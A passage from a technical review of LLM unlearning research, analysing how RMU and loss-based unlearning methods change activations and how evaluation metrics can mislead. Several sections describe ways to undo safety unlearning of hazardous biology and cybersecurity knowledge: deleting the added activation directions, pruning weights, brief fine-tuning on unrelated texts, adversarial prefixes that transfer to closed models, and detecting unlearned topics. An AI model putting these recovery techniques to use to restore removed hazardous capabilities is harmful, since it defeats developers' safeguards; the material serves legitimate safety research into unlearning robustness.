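Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined RMU in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* with a measure they call the G-effect. It is the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on some set of texts. A negative value means that the next unlearning step will raise the loss on those texts. A good method should have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and one of zero or more on everything else.

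They tested RMU in Llama 2 7B on forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors, with targets at layers 11, 22 and 33 and $c$ values of 0, 1 and 5. (The model has 32 layers, so their numbering probably counts the token embedding as a layer.) The $c = 0$ runs are a useful control because the target is the zero vector, so the loss pushes activations to be shorter without using a random direction.

Layer 22 gave the best results, and layer 33 made training notably unstable. Results also varied with $c$, especially at layers 11 and 33, and some settings worked against unlearning. Even in the better runs, the G-effects on the forget set and on other data were similar in size, as they were for gradient ascent. But that comparison covers only RMU's forget term. RMU normally also uses a retain term to counteract damage to other data, and Dang and colleagues gave that term a weight of 1,200 in their runs.

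For their final benchmark, Wang, Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other data and tuned the settings for each model, choosing layer 21 with $c = 2$ for Llama 2 7B and layer 9 with $c = 4$ for Phi-1.5. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B after forgetting 10% of the authors. Extraction strength is higher when a model needs less prompting to reproduce the original answer.

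| Model | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retained authors | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

RMU almost eliminated extraction of the forget answers but also cut extraction for the retained authors by about two-thirds. The unlearned model was still far from matching a retain-only model, with a forget-quality p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

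A target of length 2 at layer 21 seems to contradict the finding that RMU fails when the activations are longer than $c$. If Llama 2's activations at that depth are longer than 6.5, as Zephyr's are, training toward this target would shorten them, and the forgetting could not come from norm inflation. The G-effect does not measure activation length, so it cannot show whether the activations became shorter.

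The task may also influence which layer works. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, found that Adaptive RMU removed factual records such as phone numbers and addresses more effectively when applied to later layers. The entry placed fourth for both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. Perhaps a short fact is easiest to disrupt near the layers where the model retrieves the answer, while removing a broad subject such as biology requires disrupting the early processing of the text.

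### Newer models

The original settings do not transfer reliably. Ataee and Triantafillou used $c = 6.5$ and a retain weight of 1,200 on four models, training small LoRA adapters in every layer. They measured how far each update reached by the change in the model's squared gradients on several sets of texts. RMU did almost nothing to Qwen3-32B, changing its squared gradients by less than 1.5% on every set. One possible reason is that Qwen's activations are much longer than 6.5, as Zephyr's are in its later layers.

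On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU did work, lowering accuracy on WMDP by 48.4% of its original value. Adaptive RMU again forgot more, with a 53.9% drop, but it also lost more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Accuracy on MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security questions fell by 27.9% with RMU and 49.2% with Adaptive RMU. Neither method changed perplexity on Wikipedia text, so a test on general text alone would have missed this damage. Fine-tuning on 50 forget documents then restored 27 points of WMDP accuracy to the RMU model and 30 to the Adaptive RMU model.

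*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) tests both methods on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its score multiplies how far WMDP accuracy falls toward chance by how far MMLU accuracy stays above it. A model with 62% on MMLU and chance accuracy on WMDP would score 0.49, and any model with chance accuracy on MMLU would score 0. The last column shows the paper's own method, which uses a cosine loss.

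| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU clearly improved the score only on Mistral-7B, where Adaptive RMU destroyed the model's general knowledge. That collapse is hard to reconcile with the 55.7% on MMLU that Dang and colleagues reported for Adaptive RMU at layer 7 of the same model. It suggests that Adaptive RMU still needs tuning, even though it scales the target to the activation norm.

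The cosine loss helps test whether RMU needs a length target, because it trains the activation to point along $u$ regardless of length. It scored higher than RMU on three of the four models, but Atil and colleagues also made the retain weight adjust automatically during training, so the improvement may come from that change. Activations can also still grow under the cosine loss. If the original content stays in place, bringing the cosine near 1 requires adding a vector much longer than that content.

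Poorly matched settings can also make RMU look much more destructive than it was in the original experiments. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), an RMU baseline lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 63.6% to 24.7%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 57.7% to 23.0%. Other researchers have used settings far from the published values. For two forget tasks outside WMDP, *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) lists target lengths of 10 and 15 at layer 7, with the retain term weighted only 8 and 4 times as heavily as the forget term.

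A squared-distance loss has a further problem, which appears in small models. GPT-2 gives the first token of any text an activation norm of about 3,000, compared with about 87 for other tokens, so the first token's squared norm is nearly 1,200 times as large. When *Compared to What?* (2026) applied RMU at block 6, almost the whole update went into changing the first token's activation, and the model still answered every forget question correctly.

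Excluding the first token lowered forget accuracy only to 0.99, because the forget and retain prompts used the same templates and the two loss terms pulled the shared tokens in opposite directions. Restricting the loss to the last prompt token and the answer, and moving it to block 9, still failed on GPT-2. The same restricted loss worked on a Qwen3 model at block 21 of 28 after 1,000 steps.

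## Inspecting finished RMU models

The sweeps show how RMU responds to its settings, but not what a finished model does with a particular prompt. Li and colleagues released their RMU version of Zephyr-7B, so researchers can run the same text through it and the original model and compare the activations. Arditi and Chughtai did this over a few days in the summer of 2024. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports many more tests on the same model.

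### The jump after layer 7

Arditi and Chughtai gave the original model and the RMU model a handful of hazardous prompts and compared their residual streams at the last prompt token. At the end of layer 7, where RMU's loss applies, the cosine similarity between the two streams fell sharply and the RMU model's activation norm jumped. They concluded that RMU mostly works by adding a large "junk" vector to the residual stream when the text is hazardous, which makes the output incoherent.

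A low cosine similarity doesn't show that the original content is gone, because a long added vector lowers the cosine even if the original activation is intact. Multiplying the cosine by the norm ratio is more informative. If $h$ is the original model's activation and $h'$ the RMU model's, then

$$\cos(h,h')\cdot\frac{\|h'\|}{\|h\|} = \frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the fraction of the original activation that remains along its own direction. If the norm triples and the cosine falls to 0.33, the fraction is about 1, so training has only added a perpendicular vector. If the cosine instead falls to 0.1, the fraction is 0.3, so training has also cancelled most of the original activation. This interpretation is exact only if the added vector is perpendicular to $h$. RMU's $u$ leans toward the all-ones vector, so it may overlap with $h$ and shift the result.

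### One token switches it on

Łucki and colleagues examined how the change spreads within one prompt, a multiple-choice question about microbes passing on a virulence factor. They computed the cosine similarity between the activations of every pair of tokens within each model. In the RMU model, but not the original, the similarities after layer 7 changed abruptly at the 23rd token, "vir", the first piece of "virulence". From that token on, the activations had a similarity above 0.8 with one another, apart from a few formatting tokens at the end. The 22 earlier tokens were only moderately similar to each other and very different from the later ones.

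Two tokens' activations can still differ at a similarity of 0.8. If the activations share a vector of length $s$, and each also has its own content of length $H$, perpendicular to the shared vector and to the other token's content, their similarity is $s^2/(s^2+H^2)$. At 0.8, $H$ is half of $s$, and each token's own content has length 0.45 when the whole activation is normalised to length 1. RMU's loss is lowest when every forget token has the same activation, and Zephyr's RMU version had moved toward that point without reaching it. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proves that when this loss is small, the activation and the next token of the text are close to statistically independent.

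In later layers, the average similarity settled at about 0.3, so by the same formula the shared vector's part of the length fell from 89% to 55%. Later blocks probably added outputs that differed from token to token, while the shared vector stayed in the residual stream. The effect therefore looks much weaker at the last layer than at layer 7.

The change also persists once it starts. When Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU model the beginning of a correct answer, it still continued with gibberish, no matter how much of the answer they supplied.

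They also had the original Zephyr write 50-token answers to the WMDP biology questions and computed the perplexity of those answers under the RMU model. It was about 2,370, roughly 1,600 times the original model's, which means the loss rose from about 0.4 to 7.8 nats per token. Uniform guessing over Zephyr's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 nats, so flattened predictions are enough to explain the rise without any logit gap. This fits dilution better than inflated logits.

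### Measurements that can mislead

GPT-2's first token has an unusually long activation vector, and Łucki and colleagues found that the activations of Zephyr's start-of-text token and first newline tokens also lie far from all the rest. They discarded such outliers before averaging.

The first token can have a large effect on the average norm. In a 20-token prompt with GPT-2's norms, about 3,000 for the first token and 87 for each of the others, the average is 233. If unlearning doubled the norm of every token except the first, the average would rise only to 315, a ratio of 1.36 instead of 2.

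The result also depends on which token is measured. The last token comes after any trigger word, so measuring there catches the change, but in a chat prompt the last token is part of the formatting, and Łucki and colleagues found that formatting tokens were less affected. An average over the prompt includes every token before the trigger, so a trigger near the end of a long prompt might barely change it.

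The measured increase in activation norm also depends on whether a researcher averages before or after taking norms. Suppose each of 100 tokens has its own content vector of length 10, all perpendicular to one another, and RMU adds the same vector of length 6.5, perpendicular to all of them, to each token. Each token's norm rises from 10 to 11.9, an increase of 19%. The norm of the average vector rises from 1.0 to 6.6, because averaging mostly cancels the tokens' own contents but leaves the shared vector intact. Real tokens have more in common, so the contrast would be smaller, but two correct measurements of the same model could still differ severalfold.

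Scores that compare whole sets of activations have their own problems. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested 20 metrics on small Llama 3.2 models, 30 trained with the TOFU forget data and 30 without. A good metric should separate the two groups. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

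| Metric | What it compares | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | How similarly two models arrange the same texts | 0.648 |
| Logit lens | What the output matrix predicts from a middle layer | 0.927 |
| Activation patching | Whether another model can still use the activation | 0.971 |

Xu and colleagues use CKA, among other tools, to tell suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge. Lee and colleagues object that unlearning can rearrange activations without removing knowledge, so greater similarity to a retrained model doesn't imply that the knowledge is gone.

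The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. Because that matrix is fixed, the logit lens can miss knowledge that unlearning has moved into other directions. Lee and colleagues used patching, in which they copied activations from the unlearned model into a model trained on all the data and checked how much worse that model then predicted the answer. In one example, which used a different unlearning method from RMU, the answer scored as 80% erased with the logit lens and 21% erased with patching.

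The best RMU model in the comparison had a patching score of 0.667, where 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means it is erased to the level of a retrained model. The cutoff that best separated models with and without the forget data was 0.77, so this model counts as still having some of the knowledge. The score may overstate the erasure. An activation dominated by a large vector would spoil the receiving model's prediction even if all the original content were still there, and the metric would count that as erasure.

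### Deleting the added direction

If the model still has the knowledge despite the added vector, deleting that vector's direction from the activations should restore its accuracy. Deletion adds no information, so any accuracy that returns must come from knowledge still in the weights.

Arditi and Chughtai deleted one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity from the RMU model. The model mostly became coherent again on hazardous prompts, and its activations and norms moved close to the original model's. It regained about 71% of the lost accuracy on WMDP biology and about 45% on cybersecurity. But its answers still differed from the original model's. When asked about a flu mutation that confers drug resistance, the original model named one, while the edited RMU model replied that none was known.

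They concluded that RMU has a shallow part, the flooding, and a deeper part that survives its removal. Łucki and colleagues found much less of a deeper part when they allowed a separate direction for each layer:

| WMDP subject and prompt format | Original | RMU | RMU, directions deleted | Lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, chat format | 63.5% | 31.7% | 63.0% | 98% |
| Biology, plain text | 64.4% | 29.9% | 64.7% | All |
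| Cybersecurity, chat format | 41.8% | 28.9% | 41.9% | All |
| Cybersecurity, plain text | 42.6% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 93% |

Deleting the directions left MMLU accuracy within half a point of the RMU model's. The directions were estimated from other questions on the same subjects, so they could not have supplied answers to the benchmark.

The number of directions seems to explain most of the difference between the two studies. In the comparison by Łucki and colleagues, deleting a single direction at every layer gave 54.2% on biology, which matches the 71% that Arditi and Chughtai reported. RMU trains layers 5 to 7. Deleting the layer-specific directions at only those layers recovered everything, while deleting only the one at layer 7 gave 56.7%. Disturbances written at layers 5 and 6 have already affected the next blocks by the end of layer 7, so removing the vector there cannot restore what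 those blocks would have computed. A direction estimated at one layer may also fit other layers poorly.

The prompt format also mattered. In one variant, Łucki and colleagues deleted the activations' main direction of variation instead. Accuracy on biology reached 53.7% with the chat format but only 34.1% without it. Testing only plain text would have suggested that the knowledge was mostly gone.

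### Were the neurons repurposed?

Arditi and Chughtai suggested a reason for the accuracy that did not return. According to them, RMU's code changes only the output weights of the MLP neurons, which are the vectors the neurons add to the residual stream, and not the input weights. A neuron that used to respond to hazardous text by adding something useful may now add the junk vector instead. Deleting the junk would then not restore the useful contribution. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive.

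Training could have added a multiple of the direction $u$ to a neuron's stored vector $w$, or replaced $w$ with it. Deleting $u$ would leave nearly all of $w$ if the vector became $w + k\,u$, but nothing if it became $k\,u$. The near-complete recovery that Łucki and colleagues report suggests that training mostly added to the stored vectors and overwrote few of them. RMU's retain term also encourages this, because a neuron that also responds to ordinary text must keep writing what it wrote before.

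Other tests support the same conclusion. Removing the 0.9% of weights that contributed most to RMU's low scores raised biology accuracy to 54.0% and cybersecurity accuracy to 41.8%. Fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set, which doesn't contain the hazardous material, raised biology accuracy to 61.6% and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than two points. Ten unrelated texts can't teach a model virology, so the model must have retained the knowledge in some form.

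The cybersecurity figures are all less conclusive because the original model scores only about 17 points above chance on that test. One point is therefore about 7% of the accuracy that RMU removed.

### Random vectors and chosen ones

If RMU works by detecting a topic and then disrupting the computation, adding any large vector when the topic appears should have a similar effect. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested this on two small Gemma models. It used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to biology text, and set a chosen feature to a fixed negative value whenever it became active. This adds a large vector opposite to the feature's direction. The weights did not change, so the models still contained all the knowledge.

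Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect. On one WMDP question, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall when the feature was set between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model chose a wrong option with a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest natural activation on WMDP text was 10.9. Changing the answer therefore required pushing the vector well beyond its usual range in the opposite direction, not just removing the biology signal.

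Farrell and colleagues then kept the chosen features as triggers but injected the directions of randomly selected features instead. The results were mixed:

| Model | Autoencoder layer | Effect of using random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 9 | Unlearning was as strong as with the chosen directions |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | Unlearning was much weaker and damage to other text was greater |

The result for the older Gemma model supports the view that disruption is enough. The result for Gemma 2 suggests that the specific directions accounted for much of the effect there. The experiments also differed in layer, autoencoder and method of choosing features, so they don't establish which difference mattered. RMU has an advantage over these injections because its training can adapt the weights to whatever direction it is given.

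The same study found that Gemma 2B answered "A" to 62% of the multiple-choice questions after RMU, compared with 25% before. Accuracy close to chance can therefore come from a fixed preference for one letter rather than from guessing.

The longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions, so someone who knows no biology could score 42% by always choosing it, well above the 25% usually treated as the baseline. The RMU version of Zephyr scores about 30%, which is lower than a lack of knowledge alone would require, since a model that had never learned the material could still read the options and notice such patterns.

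This makes partial recoveries harder to interpret. When deleting one direction raises accuracy from about 30% to 54%, the first 12 points might come from the model regaining the ability to take the test. The rise above 42% is harder to explain unless the model kept the knowledge, and the full recovery from deleting one direction per layer leaves little doubt that it did.

### What a linear probe can show

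The strongest evidence that Li and colleagues offered that RMU removes knowledge came from linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, here to predict which of the four options is correct. If the activations encoded the correct answer but the model didn't output it, a probe might still detect it. Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance in both Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B.

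These models were unlearned with CUT, the method that RMU replaced. Li and colleagues concluded that CUT alters the model enough to prevent recall, rather than merely masking the knowledge. That conclusion depends on what the probe could detect.

A probe reads the activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. The letter of the correct option is not stored in the weights, so the model has to recall the relevant facts, compare them with the options and choose one, which takes many layers. In the original Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues could read the correct answers with the logit lens from layer 19, whereas the disturbance begins at layer 7. If the layers in between receive unusable input, they never compute an answer, so a probe can't find one at any depth. Before layer 7, a probe would find little even in the original model, because the model hasn't computed the answer yet.

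The probe and the deletion test therefore separate different possibilities:

| What happened to the knowledge | Probe on late layers | Accuracy after deleting the added direction |
|---|---|---|
| The model computes the answer and hides it near the output | Succeeds | Depends on how it is hidden |
| The facts are in the weights, but later layers can't retrieve them | Fails | Returns |
| The facts are gone from the weights | Fails | Stays low |

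If a probe fails to find knowledge in an RMU model, that is evidence against the knowledge being hidden only near the output. It doesn't show whether the knowledge was deleted or its retrieval was blocked, since the probe would fail in either case. Łucki and colleagues tested an RMU model with the logit lens, which stayed close to chance at every layer and reached at most 31.8% accuracy on biology, compared with 66.2% in the original model. Removing the directions that RMU had added then restored accuracy to 64.7%.

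Dilution alone would not hide an answer from a linear probe with enough training examples. If the answer were present at a tenth of its usual size, beside a large vector that is the same for every question, the probe could ignore the constant vector and enlarge the small signal. But WMDP then had 1,520 biology questions, which left 760 for training a probe on the 4,096 numbers in each Zephyr activation. With more input dimensions than examples, a linear probe can fit its training questions perfectly and still generalise badly, so it could have missed a weak signal.

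CUT's loss gives another reason for caution. On forget text, its target was the original activation plus a control vector. A CUT model that fully met this objective would still contain the whole original activation at that layer, so the target doesn't require the model to remove knowledge. Nobody has reported deleting CUT's added directions in the same way, so the comparison with RMU is an inference from their similar design.

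### The attacker RMU was built for

One of RMU's authors replied under Arditi and Chughtai's post that the WMDP paper had mostly considered attackers who use a model through a company's API. Such an attacker might fine-tune the model on harmful data, but the company could apply unlearning afterwards, before serving the model. The paper had therefore tested only probes and a search for adversarial prompts. The author welcomed tests against a wider range of attackers and wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning at all. "Circuit breaking", the name of a later method that extended RMU to other kinds of harm, might describe it better.

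Another author later added that the paper had acknowledged and measured the weakness against attackers who hold the weights. The paper does state that CUT fails to prevent relearning in open models.

This defence is fair to the original claims. An attacker who sees only output tokens and their logits can't delete a direction from the activations or prune weights. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed more access than RMU's designers did, but argue that open models make the stronger attacker relevant. By their stricter standard, unlearning for safety fails if any method recovers substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them with data largely unrelated to the hazardous topic.

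Some of their results matter even under the API assumption. Placing certain text before the question raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9% in biology and from 27.7% to 35.3% in cybersecurity. They needed the model's weights to find that text, but an attacker could use it without access to the weights. Prompts they had modified to avoid triggering Zephyr's RMU version also improved the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral by up to 29%, so an attacker might develop a prompt on an open model and use it on a closed one.

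Łucki and colleagues compared 24 such texts and found that the ones producing the highest accuracy did not always give the most coherent output. Others led to fluent but wrong answers. An attacker who wants instructions needs output that is both coherent and correct, which a multiple-choice score can't establish.

In the discussion under the post, its authors described refusal as a classifier in front of an intact capability, and unlearning as interference with the capability itself. RMU seems to combine the two. In Zephyr, something like a classifier responds to a single trigger token and switches on a vector that disrupts everything that follows.

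### Recognising an unlearned model

A change this regular should be easy to detect, and Łucki and colleagues found that it is. They plotted the RMU model's activations on WMDP questions and on Wikipedia text along their two main directions of variation, and a straight line almost separated the two groups. Someone with the weights could therefore find out which topics the developers had tried to remove by looking for text that triggers the change.

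In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish original from unlearned models, using either the text of the answers or the activations just before the logits. They report accuracy above 90% even on prompts unrelated to the forget set, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. Classifiers trained to recognise RMU in one model also worked well on other models.

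RMU's trace is clearer in some layers than in others. For Yi-34B, the detection study's conference poster plots activations from unrelated prompts along the direction in which they vary most. RMU's shift showed clearly at layer 13, in the output of the MLP's last weight matrix, but not at the final layer. Li and colleagues had applied RMU to Yi-34B at layer 15, which means they trained layers 13 to 15. If the detection study used the same settings, the trace appears in the first layer that RMU changed, in the kind of weights that Arditi and Chughtai say it modifies. As the final-layer result shows, later layers can obscure a change that is clear in the layers that were trained.

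A positive detection doesn't establish that a model has been unlearned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on any narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can use to identify the subject. A model trained to be better at virology might therefore be mistaken for an unlearned one. A classifier trained only on original and unlearned models can't rule this out, so it would also need examples of models fine-tuned for other purposes.

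A trace also doesn't show whether the knowledge was suppressed or removed, since either would require changing the weights. It can still cause harm, because an attacker who can't retrieve the forgotten information may still infer which targets the developers chose to unlearn, as Deepak, Mou and colleagues point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. If the target was a person's private data, the attacker learns that the data was in the training set. RMU's abrupt switch makes the target easier to infer for anyone who can read the activations, because the first token that triggers it points to the subject the developers wanted to hide.

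## Restoring parts of models unlearned with loss-based objectives

RMU adds a large vector whose direction researchers can estimate and delete, but gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO aren't designed to add one. To find out what these methods changed, researchers can put one kind of component at a time from the original model back into the unlearned one and see which brings back the old behaviour.

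### Stored vectors and their multipliers

The output of an MLP block is the sum $\sum_u n_u w_u$, where $n_u$ is the coefficient of neuron $u$ and $w_u$ is often called its value vector. In the simplest design, $n_u = f(v_u \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the normalised residual stream, $v_u$ is the neuron's input weights and $f$ is a fixed nonlinearity. Unlearning can change the block's output by changing the value vectors, the input weights or the stream that arrives from earlier layers. Changes to the input weights or the stream affect only the coefficients, so they can change the size of the output or the mix of value vectors in it without changing any value vector.

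Small training steps can move coefficients much more than value vectors. Suppose $x$ has 4,096 entries with an average magnitude of 0.8, and training shifts each input weight by 0.0001 in whichever direction raises $v_u \cdot x$. The product rises by $4{,}096 \times 0.8 \times 0.0001 = 0.33$, because the shifts add up. The same shift in every entry of a value vector moves it a distance of only 0.0064.

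In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested which of these changes matters in models unlearned by fine-tuning methods such as gradient ascent and NPO. They restored the original value vectors, coefficients and attention states separately, and measured the effect of each with a knowledge recovery score, which rises as the model's output gets closer to the original model's.

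Restoring the value vectors alone gave a score below 0.001. Restoring coefficients and attention states recovered much more, and the coefficients in the deepest layers had the largest effect.

The near-zero score for value vectors is ambiguous when taken alone. A neuron with a coefficient of zero adds nothing to the stream, so repairing its value vector can't help, whether or not unlearning had damaged it. The two tests have to be read together, as a single neuron illustrates:

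| What unlearning changed | Restoring the value vector alone | Restoring the coefficient alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient set to zero, vector intact | Recovers nothing | Recovers everything |
| Coefficient intact, vector overwritten | Recovers everything | Recovers nothing |
| Coefficient set to zero, vector overwritten | Recovers nothing | Recovers nothing |

Hong and colleagues' results mostly match the first row. If unlearning had overwritten the relevant value vectors, restoring the original coefficients would have recovered little, because they would have multiplied the wrong vectors.

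### Did the coefficients grow?

A changed coefficient is not necessarily a larger one. Take a layer with two perpendicular value vectors of length 1, where the first supports the forgotten answer and the second supports a competitor. Unlearning can put the competitor ahead in three ways:

| Change | Coefficients | Output length | Norm inflation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (3, 1) | 3.2 | – |
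| The answer's coefficient shrinks | (0, 1) | 1.0 | No |
| The two swap | (1, 3) | 3.2 | No |
| The competitor's coefficient grows | (3, 9) | 9.5 | Yes |

Restoring the coefficients to (3, 1) reverses all three changes, so a recovery score can't be used to tell which one occurred. Hong and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence that unlearning changed the coefficients, but not that it inflated them.

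*Erase or Hide?* provides the closest evidence on direction. It measured how much each activation helps or hurts the forgotten answer by multiplying the activation by the derivative of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A positive product means that the activation supports the answer, and a negative product means that it opposes the answer. The paper compared gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, RMU and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had to forget facts about celebrities. For most of these methods, opposition to the answer grew much more than support for it fell.

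That pattern resembles the last row of the table, but influence can grow either because the activation grew or because the probability became more sensitive to it. Sensitivity depends on the model's confidence. In a choice between two options, the derivative contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.33, that factor rises 22-fold, so both support and opposition would appear to grow even if no activation changed size. This could help explain why GradDiff also increased some of the positive influences, which *Erase or Hide?* calls surprising.

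A training experiment in the same paper is harder to explain away. It added a penalty to GradDiff that discourages negative influence from growing, then fine-tuned each unlearned model and measured how well it answered forget questions that the fine-tuning had not covered:

| Forget set | Fine-tuning data | GradDiff | GradDiff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity facts | 10% of the forget set | 48.1% | 14.8% |
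| Celebrity facts | Unrelated instructions | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| TOFU authors | 10% of the forget set | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| TOFU authors | Unrelated instructions | 21.0% | 21.1% |

The penalty made forgetting last longer in three of the four tests. In the fourth, neither model had recovered much, since both had scored between 17% and 20% before fine-tuning. Suppressive activations thus seem to account for part of the fragility, though the penalty limits their influence, not their length. NPO without the penalty also held up fairly well on the celebrity facts, at 18.3% and 18.6%.

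The two studies place the change in different components. Hong and colleagues found the largest effect in the MLP coefficients of the last layers, whereas *Erase or Hide?* found the opposition mainly in the query and key vectors of attention, which determine which positions each token attends to. The studies may disagree only in degree, since restoring attention states also recovered a good deal in Hong and colleagues' study.

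### What a restored activation brings with it

Value vectors are weights, but coefficients and attention states are activations that the original model computed with all its knowledge intact, so copying them into the unlearned model may also copy the answer. In the TOFU experiment by Kim and colleagues, copying one hidden state into a model trained only on the retain set was enough for it to predict every forget token, although that model had no suppressed knowledge of the fictitious authors to recover.

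The same could happen with coefficients from the deepest layers, where the original model's answer is often already determined. A good control would be to make the same repair in a model that never learned the facts and count only the recovery beyond what that model shows. Without this control, the recovery Hong and colleagues found shows where unlearning acted and that the rest of the model can still turn the original coefficients into the original output. It doesn't show that the unlearned model could produce those coefficients itself, or that every fact is intact.

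Lee and colleagues' patching test avoids this problem because it copies states from the unlearned model, so the patch can contain the answer only if that model computed it. However, the receiving model still stores the facts and may retrieve them in its later layers. Lee and colleagues therefore first patch in states from a retain-only model, and use only the layers where this lowers the answer's average log-probability by more than 0.05.

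They checked the score on models that had learned only some of the forget authors. Models trained without a tenth of these authors scored 0.10 to 0.15, where 1 means erased, and models trained without half of them scored 0.46 to 0.50. The score therefore roughly matches the fraction of authors a model never learned, but, as with a linear probe, knowledge that is only blocked can still register as erased.

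### Where the activations begin to differ

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, compared activations before and after unlearning at every layer. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on its fictitious authors. They then unlearned 1% of those authors, mainly using DPO with "I don't know" replies as the preferred answers, and repeated the behavioural tests with gradient ascent and NPO.

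In the first two-thirds of Qwen's layers, the activation at the last token of a question kept nearly the same direction, though it changed slightly more for Chinese. Most of the drop in cosine similarity came in the remaining third. This fits the restoration results, in which the last layers mattered most.

Cosine similarity ignores length, and Xiang and colleagues also scaled every activation to length 1 before measuring distances. Their profile would look the same if activation norms had doubled, so it can't detect norm inflation. A high cosine is also weaker evidence than it seems that the state is unchanged, because even unrelated questions had similar activations in these models. Even with a cosine of 0.99, the perpendicular change can be 14% of the activation's length.

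Part of the change in activations was common to all questions. The distance between the average activations before and after unlearning stayed about the same across layers for most languages, while the distance for individual questions grew sharply near the output. Xiang and colleagues tried to remove the common part with a steering vector. They built it by unlearning a different group of authors and recording how the activations moved on English questions about that group. They then scaled this movement to half or more of the current activation's length and subtracted it from the activations at three consecutive layers of the original unlearned model.

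The subtraction recovered about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, while random vectors of matching size recovered much less. This is stronger evidence of surviving knowledge than recovery from restoring the original activations, because a vector computed from other authors can't contain the missing answers. Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength and number of layers on the forget questions, so the figures are closer to a best case for an attacker than to a typical one. The knowledge behind the half that Qwen did not regain could be gone, or hidden in a way that subtracting one direction per layer can't reverse.

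*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found that updating only the last two layers gave poor unlearning, even though the gradients there were large. Small weight changes in earlier layers may therefore be necessary, with their effects becoming visible in the activations only after later layers amplify them.

The multilingual results also fit poorly with a change confined to the layers that produce one language. A Qwen model fine-tuned in Turkish on the authors scored 99% on Turkish questions and 11% on English ones. Unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, so it must have changed something that both languages use.

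### When collapse can be reversed

Most of these experiments involve modest amounts of unlearning, but Xu and colleagues varied the amount. After a single request, their measures of activation similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer of Yi-6B, and brief fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy. After 100 requests, recovery depended on the learning rate for NPO and random labels, as it did in the earlier gradient ascent runs. The table shows accuracy on the forget set after unlearning and again after fine-tuning on the forget texts. Accuracy before unlearning was 78.9%.

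| Method | Low rate: unlearned | Low rate: fine-tuned | High rate: unlearned | High rate: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 9.1% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| NPO | 51.0% | 82.7% | 37.8% | 57.0% |
| Random labels | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.0% | 4.3% |

The random-label method trains the model to predict randomly chosen tokens in place of the true ones, which pushes it toward nearly uniform predictions. This objective doesn't reward an ever larger logit gap, yet the model collapses and recovers in almost the same way as it does with gradient ascent. Reversible suppression therefore doesn't require a loss that pushes logits apart without limit.

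Xu and colleagues explain the difference between the two rates with a simplified network in which unlearning perturbs every layer a little. The change in the output contains one term for each perturbed layer, one for each pair of layers, and so on. In a 32-layer network where each perturbation has relative size $\epsilon$, the single-layer terms are roughly bounded by $32\epsilon$ and the pair terms by $496\epsilon^2$. At $\epsilon = 0.001$ these bounds are 0.032 and 0.0005, so the layers hardly interact. At $\epsilon = 0.05$ they are 1.6 and 1.24, and undoing the change in one layer no longer undoes its effect in combination with the others. The simplified network leaves out residual connections and normalisation, so it explains the pattern only qualitatively.

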